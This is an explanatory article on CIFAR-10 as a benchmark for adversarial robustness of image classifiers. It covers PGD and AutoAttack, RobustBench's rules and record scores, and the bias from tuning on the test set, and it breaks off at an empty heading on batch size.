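# CIFAR-10 as a test of adversarial robustness, and the cost of tuning on its test set

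## Background: the images, the attacks and the three kinds of data

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small colour pictures, each with one of ten labels, that machine-learning researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. Most of them also use it to test adversarial robustness, which is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label after someone has deliberately made small changes to the image. A robustness study involves many choices, such as how long to train, which optimiser settings to use, and how to crop and distort the training images. Researchers often make those choices using the same 10,000 test images on which they report their results.

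### The images

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton built CIFAR-10 from a much larger collection called Tiny Images. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) describes how both datasets were made. The Tiny Images team typed roughly 75,000 nouns into several search engines and gathered 80 million pictures, many of which did not match the search term. The CIFAR-10 team paid students to pick out pictures that did, checked the labels themselves, and removed near-duplicates. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *CIFAR-10* entry (2021) notes that Tiny Images was later retracted because some of its pictures from the web contained sensitive material. The retraction makes it harder to draw new test images from the same source.

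The official download page, Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, lists ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 6,000 images, and the classes do not overlap (pickup trucks count as neither automobiles nor trucks). Every image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, green and blue value of one byte each. A classifier therefore receives an image as a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255.

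CIFAR-10 is officially divided into 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. The training images come in five files of 10,000, but these are only a storage format. The images are in random order, so one file may hold more cats than another. There is no official third set, so anyone who wants one has to take it from the training images.

### Adversarial examples and the budget

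An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put this formally. Let $g$ be a classifier that gives each class $k$ a score $g_k$ and picks the class with the highest one, and let $x$ be an image that it correctly labels as $c$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

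$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \leq \varepsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^{3072}.$$

The formula sets three conditions: the classifier mislabels $z$, $z$ lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, and $z$ is still a valid image, with every value between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness) after rescaling from 0–255. The limit $\varepsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, the distance $d$ is usually the largest change to any one of the 3,072 values, written $\ell_\infty$, and the budget is usually 8/255.

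That is 8 steps on a scale of 255, or about 3% of the brightness range. A value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 may become anything from 0 to 11. The limit applies to each value separately, though, so an attacker may shift all 3,072 of them at once, each in whichever direction does the most damage, and many tiny pushes can add up to a large change in the classifier's output. (Notation varies. Some papers write $\varepsilon = 8$ for the same budget, and others use 0.031, which is 7.9 steps and so very slightly easier to defend against.)

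The budget has to be small for the test to be meaningful. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public ranking of robust models, explain that researchers choose $\varepsilon$ so that the true label should stay the same for every image within that budget. An image of a frog still shows a frog after 8/255 of noise is added, so a classifier that labels it "truck" is wrong. They also call this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient, since many harmless changes, such as a small rotation, fall outside the budget.

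### Adversarial training and the PGD step

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked versions of its training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

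The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the inner maximum is the largest loss $L$ that any permitted change $\delta$ can cause. The set of permitted changes, $\mathcal{S}$, contains those that move no single value by more than $\varepsilon$, here 8/255. The loss grows as the classifier puts less probability on the right label, so the inner maximum is the worst an attacker could do to that image. The goal is to find the network weights $\theta$ that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ from which images come.

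Nobody has access to $\mathcal{D}$ itself, so in practice the average becomes a sum over the training images, as Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) write it in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Training therefore lowers the worst-case loss on those 50,000 images, and the formula doesn't guarantee that other images will benefit equally.

The inner maximum has no exact solution that anyone can compute at this scale, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. One step is

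$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each of the 3,072 values in the current image $x^t$, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The function sgn keeps only the sign of the gradient, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Suppose a value was 120 in the original, a random starting shift has made it 123, and $\alpha$ is 2 steps. If raising the value keeps raising the loss, it goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. It stays at 128 unless the gradient changes sign.

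Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 during training on CIFAR-10 and twenty steps in their hardest test. The number in a name like PGD-10 is the number of steps.

Each round of adversarial training runs PGD on a batch of images, then updates the weights on the attacked images as if they were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst-case point gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Neural networks are not smooth in the required sense, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily.

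Adversarial training is slow. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021), training a ResNet-18 (a common, fairly small image network) on CIFAR-10 took 1.66 hours in the ordinary way and 18 hours with ten PGD steps per update, on the same hardware. The second run took about eleven times as long, as expected from ten extra passes through the network per update. A researcher has to repeat the training for every setting tried.

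### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share it labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the image unaltered is one of the permitted perturbations. Some papers instead report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy.

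The wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. The network and the perturbation budget were the same each time, and accuracy fell further because the search for a damaging change was more thorough.

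Those falling numbers point to a problem with the phrase "every permitted perturbation". Checking them all is out of reach; the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. What researchers do is run an attack and count the images that survive it. If the attack succeeds on an image, the classifier is certainly not robust there. If it fails, the classifier may be robust or the attack may have missed something. The mistakes all go in one direction, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can only lower it. (Certification methods work from the other side and prove lower bounds, but these are often far too pessimistic.)

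The looseness of the upper bound depends on the model as well as the attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found nearly the same loss each time, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture held up reasonably well for their own CIFAR-10 model. When Croce and Hein tested it with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, its robust accuracy fell from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

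A single attack can greatly overestimate a model's robustness. On a classifier by Atzmon and colleagues with 81.30% clean accuracy, an improved PGD using the standard cross-entropy loss left 79.67% of the test images correctly classified, while the full set of four attacks left 40.22%. When a classifier is extremely confident in the right label, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the class scores by a constant restores the gradient and lets the attack work, without changing the classifier's decisions.

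Measured robust accuracy can be too high because the attack is weak or because the model was chosen using the test images. Switching to a stronger attack afterwards does not by itself fix the second problem.

### Training, validation and test sets

Researchers use the training set to fit the network's weights. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the rule "Anything goes on the training set", and a network may memorise the set outright. Researchers use a validation set, made up of images held out from training, to choose settings that are not fitted during training: which saved copy of the model to keep, how much weight decay (a penalty on large weights) to apply, and how heavily to distort the training images. These settings are called hyperparameters. The test set is used at the end to estimate how well the finished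 classifier does on new images.

Researchers want to know a classifier's error rate over the whole distribution of images. Recht and colleagues explain that, by standard results on averages, the error rate on a large test set is close to this as long as the classifier does not depend on the test set. For a classifier fixed in advance with an accuracy near 50%, 10,000 images give a standard error of about half a percentage point, and the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

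Choosing by the score breaks this. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, split the score of a setting $\lambda$ into two parts,

$$A(\lambda, \mathcal{D}) + B(\lambda, D_{\text{test}}),$$

where $A$ is the accuracy over the whole distribution and $B$ is the accident of which images happened to land in the test set. Now train thirty models with different settings and keep the one with the highest sum. It probably has a high $A$, which is the point of the exercise, but it probably has a favourable $B$ too. On new images $B$ would be different and the luck would be gone, while the published number still contains it.

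The same paper uses "validation-tuning" to mean choosing the setting with the best validation score and reporting that model's test score. It uses "test-tuning" to mean choosing the setting with the best test score and reporting that score. For the same pool of trained models, the test-tuned score is always at least as high as the validation-tuned one, because it is the highest test score in the pool. The best validation score is inflated for the same reason, so a test set is still needed alongside a validation set.

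Researchers can overfit to a test set without using a program that searches over its images. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a paper on estimating this kind of overfitting, contrasts an experimenter who designs a batch of models blind and tests them all at once with one who sees the scores of earlier models before designing the next. With ten thousand test images or more, the blind experimenter runs little risk of overfitting. Each new design by the other experimenter can carry some information about the test set. This happens both within and between research groups, since people build on whatever scored well in someone else's paper. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) takes the strict view that a test set which has leaked information to the modeller can never fully be a test set again. It recommends keeping several test sets and demoting each to a validation set after use, but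 CIFAR-10 comes with only one.

A validation set is easy to make, but it leaves fewer images to train on. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* held out 500 random training images from each CIFAR-10 class, trained on the remaining 45,000, monitored progress on the 5,000 held-out images, and reported results on the official test set. On CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes and only 500 training images in each, the results were more sensitive to losing training images, so the researchers went back to using the full training set.

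### Two things called overfitting

The word "overfitting" has two meanings in this literature, and they are easy to confuse because both involve a disappointing score on unseen images.

Rice and colleagues use the term "robust overfitting" for a decline that happens within a single training run. After a certain point, further adversarial training keeps improving the classifier's resistance to attack on the training images but reduces it on images left out of training, because the weights have become too specific to the 50,000 training images. The decline appears on any images left out of training, whether or not researchers have used them before. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the decline.

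Adaptive overfitting comes from reusing the test set. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, studies this problem. Researchers' choices become too specific to the 10,000 test images, so scores rise more on those images than on new ones from the same source. Detecting this requires images that played no part in the choices, because training curves on CIFAR-10 don't reveal it.

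Robust overfitting can occur without a biased test score, and vice versa. A researcher who never consults the test set during training and reports the last checkpoint may have a badly overfitted model, but its low score is fair. A researcher who tests every checkpoint on the test images and publishes the best avoids most of the robust overfitting, but the score is no longer an unbiased estimate. In adversarial training, the first problem leads to the second because the last checkpoint is often poor. Researchers then have to choose an earlier one, and the test set is the only official set of images CIFAR-10 provides that they can use to choose it. Rice and colleagues warn that stopping by test performance "leaks test set information".

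## How CIFAR-10 became the standard test, and what its scores mean now

Krizhevsky published CIFAR-10 in 2009 for ordinary image classification. Its use as a robustness benchmark mostly goes back to 2017, when Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist adversarial attacks and invited others to try to break it.

### A public challenge and a budget of 8

*cifar10 challenge* (2017) let attackers change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. Each entry was an altered copy of all 10,000 test images. The organisers published the training code and the architecture but at first kept the weights secret. They also posted a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file so that anyone could later check that they hadn't swapped the model. Without the weights, an attacker can't compute the model's gradients and has to build the altered images on a similar network, hoping they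 will also fool the challenge model.

On 12 July 2017 the organisers entered a few standard attacks of this kind, and the strongest cut accuracy to 63.39%. They released the model's weights on 10 December and opened a second ranking for attackers with full access. Twenty-step PGD, using the model's real gradients, cut accuracy to 47.04%. Tianhang Zheng's attack cut it to 44.71% in August 2018. AutoAttack cut it only slightly further in 2020, to 44.04%, and few other defences of that period held up so well.

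The challenge centred on the test images from the start. Its code also included a script that scored each new checkpoint, apparently on the same images, so anyone who reused the code could watch the test score during training.

Researchers seem to have adopted the 8/255 budget mainly to make their results comparable, as there is no mathematical reason to prefer it. When Croce and Hein retested published defences in 2020, their main comparison included 28 deterministic CIFAR-10 models with a limit on how much each pixel value could change. Of these, 25 used 8/255 and three used 0.031, which is nearly the same. Croce and colleagues then chose 8/255 for the RobustBench leaderboard because it was already established in the literature.

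### Why not MNIST or ImageNet

MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, was the other common test in 2017, and it left too little room for improvement. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they ran, compared with 45.8% for their CIFAR-10 network. They ran a public challenge for MNIST as well. According to *mnist challenge* (2017), the best initial attack with full access to the network left 89.62% accuracy in November 2017. Twelve further entries over almost four years lowered this to 88.00%, and the organisers stopped accepting submissions in May 2022. For another MNIST model, AutoAttack left 93.96% accuracy while a mathematical proof guaranteed at least 93.32%, so the true figure was known to within about 0.6 points.

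ImageNet, by contrast, requires a lot of computation. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, each image has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Adversarial training adds to the computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation for a training iteration with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary one. A university group can do this training on CIFAR-10, perhaps several times over, but much less easily on ImageNet. Testing also takes a lot of computation, and Croce and Hein used only 1,000 images to test their ImageNet models.

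Difficulty and computing requirements don't fully explain CIFAR-10's popularity. CIFAR-100 is harder and has the same number of images at the same size, yet the 2021 version of RobustBench had 63 CIFAR-10 entries under the per-pixel limit, compared with 14 for CIFAR-100 and 6 for ImageNet. The most likely reason CIFAR-10 had more entries than CIFAR-100 is that it already had baselines. Researchers could compare a new defence with dozens of published results, or download a model that many others had already attacked and test a new attack on it.

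ImageNet has been catching up since. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 CIFAR-10 models, 38 CIFAR-100 models and 30 ImageNet models in July 2026.

Researchers usually tried new attacks on two models, the one by Mądry and colleagues and one trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training whose loss weighs clean accuracy against robustness. Croce and colleagues warned that some attacks may have overfitted to these shared baselines. On the Mądry model, the best attack beat the second best by 0.03 percentage points, or three images out of 10,000.

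### How published defences fell

Before 2020, researchers mostly tested their own defences with attacks they had set up themselves. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, without adjusting it for any of them, and got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in 48 cases. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For the other model, the scores differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used a very compute-intensive attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. All nine defences with a random component also scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

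These errors changed the ranking as well as the scores. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of exactly 8/255, the two highest reported scores were 68.7% (Zhang and Xu) and 66.9% (Wang and Zhang). AutoAttack lowered these to 36.45% and 26.93%, which placed both models among the weaker defences in the list and well below the 2017 baseline, which scored 44.04%.

Models trained with straightforward adversarial training lost much less, often around 3 points. For example, the TRADES model fell from 56.43% to 53.08%, and the early-stopped model by Rice and colleagues fell from 58% to 53.42%. Even a drop of that size is large compared with the gains many papers report, so robust accuracies measured with PGD shouldn't be compared directly with those measured with AutoAttack.

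Croce and Hein blame the overestimates on three habits. Most authors used PGD with a fixed step size, which makes the loss level off after a few steps, so an attack with 1,000 steps may be hardly stronger than one with 50. They also used the cross-entropy loss, whose gradients can vanish, and relied on one kind of attack, so a defence that happened to block that attack looked robust against all attacks.

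### What AutoAttack does

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, and each one gets only the images that survived the attacks before it:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. This version of PGD takes 100 steps and chooses its own step size, starting at 2ε. At set points it checks its progress. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled at an unchanged step size, it halves the step and restarts from the best image found so far.
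2. Auto-PGD on another loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). On CIFAR-10 it tries each of the nine wrong classes as a target.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that pushes the image into a wrong class, again with nine targets. The attack succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
4. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. It uses only the classifier's output scores, so a defence can't stop it by hiding or flattening the gradient.

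An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

The DLR loss is the main new ingredient. In its simplest form, for an image of class $c$ and a classifier that gives each class $k$ the score $g_k$, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{k \neq c} g_k - g_c}{g_{(1)} - g_{(3)}},$$

where $g_{(1)}$ and $g_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the closest rival's score minus that of the right class, so it turns positive once the attack succeeds. The denominator removes the scale. If the right class scores 9 and the next two score 6 and 2, the loss is −3/7, or about −0.43. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 makes the classifier look far more confident but leaves the loss at −0.43, so the attack still has a gradient to follow. (AutoAttack's version replaces the closest rival with the target class and adjusts the denominator slightly.)

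A model by Xiao and colleagues shows why the mixture of attacks matters. Its clean accuracy was 79.28% and its reported robust accuracy was 52.4%. When each attack was run separately on the whole test set, FAB broke no images, the two Auto-PGD attacks reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

Even that was too generous. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

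### RobustBench and its rules

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around AutoAttack in 2020. It has a public leaderboard and a library of downloadable models. A standard attack can only give trustworthy results on models that it is able to attack properly, so they accept only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- The output has a nonzero gradient with respect to the input, at least in general. Some defences round the pixel values first, which leaves gradient-based attacks with nothing to follow.
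- The classifier gives the same output each time for the same image. Randomness makes the gradients noisy, and it also changes what robust accuracy means.
- The classifier doesn't run an optimisation loop while classifying, because computing gradients through such a loop is very hard or very expensive.

These conditions exclude some defences that might be good, but the organisers preferred that to a leaderboard full of inflated scores. They promised to relax the conditions once someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded types of defence.

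*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a defence that adds a new final layer to existing robust models. The layer compares an image's features with reference points, some of which it computes from the batch of images it is classifying. Small changes to the input can make these reference points jump, and Wang warns that this makes standard gradient attacks ineffective. Wang therefore designed a new attack that uses several substitute models, including the original classifier, and reports that the layer makes leading models more robust. That may well be right, but a score from a custom attack isn't directly comparable with the AutoAttack scores on the leaderboard.

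A new entry also needs a public paper and the model's weights, which the organisers use to run AutoAttack themselves. The rules don't cover which images researchers may use to choose their model.

The Xiao model led to a warning in AutoAttack that its result may be unreliable. The warning appears if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the three gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should normally be weaker than those attacks, and its success suggests that the gradients were misleading.

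The leaderboard also has a "best known" column for the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has measured with a valid attack. This is often only slightly below the AutoAttack score. The leading model of 2021, for example, scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% in the best known column. For some entries, finding the lowest score took a more specific attack. *Initial Query*, a page on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, has a copy of the table that includes a defence built on top of an older robust model. The defence's best known score, 64.20%, came from adding examples made on the older model to AutoAttack.

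AutoAttack is also public and fixed, so people can design defences around it, deliberately or not. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a later attack by Guo and colleagues that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences, so even an AutoAttack score can overstate a defence's robustness.

### The record scores

Much of the progress since 2019 has come from training on more images, so scores with and without them should be listed separately. Carmon and colleagues (2019) added images from outside CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues (2020) and Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) reported results with and without extra images. From 2023, the record-setting models trained on images that another model generated to resemble CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues held the record first, followed by Peng and colleagues, who changed the network's architecture, and then by Bartoldson and colleagues.

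| Year | Model | CIFAR-10 training images only | With extra or generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 44.04% | |
| 2019 | TRADES (budget 0.031) | 53.08% | |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 57.14% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 60.07% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | | 71.07% |
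| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | | 73.71% |

The extra images raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points for Gowal and colleagues and by 6.5 for Rebuffi and colleagues. RobustBench's "extra data" mark doesn't cleanly separate models trained with extra images from those trained without them. In 2021 the leaderboard listed a model at 64.58% as using no extra data, although it was trained on a million generated images.

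Some of the gains in the table are small. Peng and colleagues improved on the previous record by 0.38 points, or 38 images, while the standard error at this accuracy is about 0.45 points. The comparison uses the same images for both models, so some of the chance variation cancels out. Even so, choosing a checkpoint or a setting on the test set could plausibly account for part of such a small lead.

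The highest score on the leaderboard came from modifying a model that was already trained. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, froze the weights of the 73.71% network and inserted an operation before each activation function. For each channel of features, they computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training images. The operation replaces any value within $\alpha\sigma$ of the mean with the mean and leaves other values unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the label, but an attacker can exploit them. Robust accuracy rose to 75.28% and clean accuracy hardly changed.

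This record calls for a little caution for two reasons. Amini and colleagues tried a range of values for $\alpha$ and kept the one that gave the best robustness while leaving clean accuracy nearly unchanged. If they ran this search on the test images, the record is a test-tuned score. The operation is also flat around the mean, where most of the values lie, so its gradient there is zero, which is why they added it after training. Attacks can still follow the gradients of the network as a whole, but attacks designed for this operation matter more here than for the other records.

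Bunzel still lists this model as the most robust of the 98 in July 2026, with 93.6% clean accuracy. None of the 98 dates from after 2024, which could mean that progress under these rules has stalled, that people have stopped submitting, or that the organisers update the list less often. There are hints of the last explanation. In June 2025, RobustBench's home page still advertised "120+ models", the same number as in the 2021 paper, while Bunzel found 186 across four of its leaderboards.

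### A ceiling near 90%

A perfect score on this benchmark would be 100%, but it is probably out of reach. Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robustness grows with the size of the network and the amount and quality of the training data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images, from generators of very different quality, and fitted this formula to the loss under attack:

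$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, leaving $E'$. Both $B'$ and $E'$ get smaller as the generated images get closer to real ones. With perfect images and an unlimited network and dataset size, the fitted loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

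The formula implied that the previous record holder had used too large a network and too few images. A network less than a third of the size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%, compared with the previous record of 70.69%.

The 90% limit is more speculative. The researchers estimate that reaching it would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their record model took a little over $10^{21}$, so the prediction extends the curve by about nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes one family of networks and one training method. The researchers fitted the formula to losses on the CIFAR-10 test images, then used it to choose the networks whose test scores they reported. That is a form of test-set selection, though probably a mild one, since a formula with seven constants can't fit much of the chance variation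 across dozens of training runs.

Human labelling gives better evidence for the limit. AutoAttack fooled the 73.71% model on 2,629 test images, and three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. The humans were right on about 64% of them. Assuming they would also have been right on the other 7,371 images, which the model got right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

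The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one human did so with high confidence. That rule made 727 of the 2,629 images invalid. Most of the humans made the same mistake as the model on 39% of the invalid images, because the attack had made those images look like another class. The rest were too unclear to recognise.

For about 7% of the test set, then, a change of 8/255 can alter what the image shows, contrary to the assumption behind the budget. Random noise of that size doesn't do this, but an attack on a very robust model has to change the features the model relies on, and people seem to rely on some of the same features. Excluding those images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%.

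The study had only four judges, and three of them worked on the project. The attacks also targeted the model, not the judges, so 90.46% isn't human robustness in the same sense as the model's score. Some of the images were hard even before they were attacked. The judges' accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, which implies that they mislabelled roughly 11–15% of the originals. Still, given the study, it is hard to treat the gap between 75% and 100% as a measure of how much better a classifier could get.

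### What the score leaves out

Robust accuracy doesn't show how much accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) a model loses when it is trained for robustness. Across the 98 models, Bunzel found a mean clean accuracy of 87.49%, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.50%. Part of that 12-point gap comes from comparing older architectures with newer ones. The mean gap is 7.6 points when the robust models are compared with ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar architecture. The ten most robust models have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%.

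Average robust accuracy also hides differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that it varied widely and was especially low for deer. An image also counts as a failure whether one permitted change in a billion fools the classifier or nearly all of them do. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) is an attempt to measure that difference, using the same budget of 8/255.

The biggest omission from the scores is any attack outside the budget. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 points between the average and worst-case robustness of leading models when the test covers several kinds of limit. That figure comes from one author's own software, but it agrees with an earlier study by Dai and colleagues, who tried nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models. The models did worse than random guessing against the attack that was worst for each.

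Real attackers may not start from a test image. In 2018, Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* announced a contest in which attackers could submit any picture. A defence lost if it confidently classified a picture as a bird when all the human labellers agreed it was a bicycle.

The benchmark's maintainers accept most of this. Croce and colleagues write that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. They defend small-perturbation robustness mainly for its other uses. The RobustBench website lists studies that used this robustness to adapt networks to new tasks, make their decisions easier to interpret, and stabilise the training of image generators. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tend to be more accurate on altered versions of the dataset.

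Bartoldson and colleagues, who themselves call CIFAR-10 a "toy" dataset, give a different reason to keep working on it. They argue that if nobody can make a classifier robust on such simple images, doing so for much larger general-purpose models may be impractical or even impossible.

Researchers also use RobustBench's models to test new attacks, because the models are public and well studied. This use doesn't depend on the ranking. In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced an attack that changes only a few pixels, and compared it with older attacks on nine of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models.

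## Choosing the checkpoint and the optimiser settings

In 2023, Peng and colleagues beat the CIFAR-10 record for robust accuracy by 0.38 points, but a different weight decay or a checkpoint saved too late can lower robust accuracy by more than five points.

Most of the evidence comes from two studies. Rice and colleagues trained more than 75 models to study why robust accuracy falls late in adversarial training. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, started from a default recipe for plain adversarial training with PGD and varied its settings. Both studies used the 8/255 budget and worked mainly with a ResNet-18 and a larger Wide ResNet. Their scores below are from the best checkpoint of each run unless otherwise noted, because the last checkpoint is usually worse.

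### The settings and their usual values

Nearly everyone trains these networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Zimmer and Karame (2026), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, write each update of the weights in three parts:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, x_i, y_i) + \lambda\theta_t, \qquad v_t = \mu v_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta v_t.$$

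In adversarial training, $x_i$ is the attacked version of an image, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step. The batch size $B$ is the number of images used to estimate the gradient, and a larger batch gives a less noisy estimate. The weight decay $\lambda$ pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size, and the momentum $\mu$ is the share of the previous step that carries over into the next. Common CIFAR-10 defaults are $\eta = 0.1$, $B = 128$, $\lambda = 0.0005$ and $\mu = 0.9$. With this batch size, one epoch, or pass through the 50,000 training images, takes 391 updates.

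In practice the values vary a lot. Pang and colleagues collected the settings of 21 adversarial training methods from the papers and their code:

| Setting | Range over 21 methods | Most common value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial or peak learning rate | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.1 (14 methods) |
| Epochs | 30 to 300 | 200 (8 methods) |
| Batch size | 32 to 256 | 128 (11 methods) |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 to 0.0005 | 0.0002 (9 methods) |
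| Early stopping of training | 2 methods | no early stopping (19 methods) |

Many of these values seem to be copied from earlier work. Pang and colleagues trace the weight decay of 0.0002 to the original work by Mądry and colleagues, while 0.0005 is more common elsewhere in deep learning. Researchers generally use the same network when they compare methods, but they give these settings less attention. A two-point difference between two papers could therefore come from the method or from the settings that came with the code.

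### Learning rate and schedule

The usual schedule starts the learning rate at 0.1 and divides it by ten once or twice. Rice and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and divided it after epochs 100 and 150. Pang and colleagues trained for 110 epochs and divided it after epochs 100 and 105.

The first drop in the learning rate has a large and sudden effect. The public code for the first study, *robust overfitting* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), includes the log of a small network whose learning rate fell after 60 epochs. The network's robust accuracy on the test images had hardly improved over the previous thirty epochs, but it rose from 47.2% to 51.7% in the epoch after the drop.

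Rice and colleagues also tried smoother learning-rate schedules on the small network: a linear decline, a cosine curve, a cycle that rises and then falls, and a staircase of small drops over 500 epochs. All reached a lower peak robust accuracy than the schedule with sudden drops.

They then tuned the sudden drop in learning rate, changing one value at a time from a baseline that peaked at 53.3%. Moving the drop to epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90 gave between 52.6% and 53.1%. A starting rate of 0.08 made no difference, while 0.5 lowered the peak to 49.0%. The rate after the drop mattered a bit more, with 0.05 giving 50.7% and 0.006 giving 54.0%, the best of the thirteen results.

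The bad settings in this sweep are clearly bad, but the 0.7-point gain from the best one, 0.006, is much less certain. Its score is the highest of thirteen, each of which is already the highest that any checkpoint of that run reached on the test images. The gain is also close to the half-point standard error of each score, and 0.01 might well have scored higher than 0.006 in a second run with a different random seed.

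Choosing the length of the schedule can serve the same purpose as early stopping. Rice and colleagues trained a network against a one-step attack, with a learning rate that rose and then fell to zero over 50 epochs. The final checkpoint had 46.8% robust accuracy, slightly above the 46.3% of the best checkpoint from a 200-epoch run with sudden drops in the learning rate. They had to pick the number of epochs carefully, because the final model was weak with too few and overfitted with too many. A paper that reports its last checkpoint may therefore still depend on a choice of when to stop, made beforehand by trying several schedule lengths.

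### Batch size

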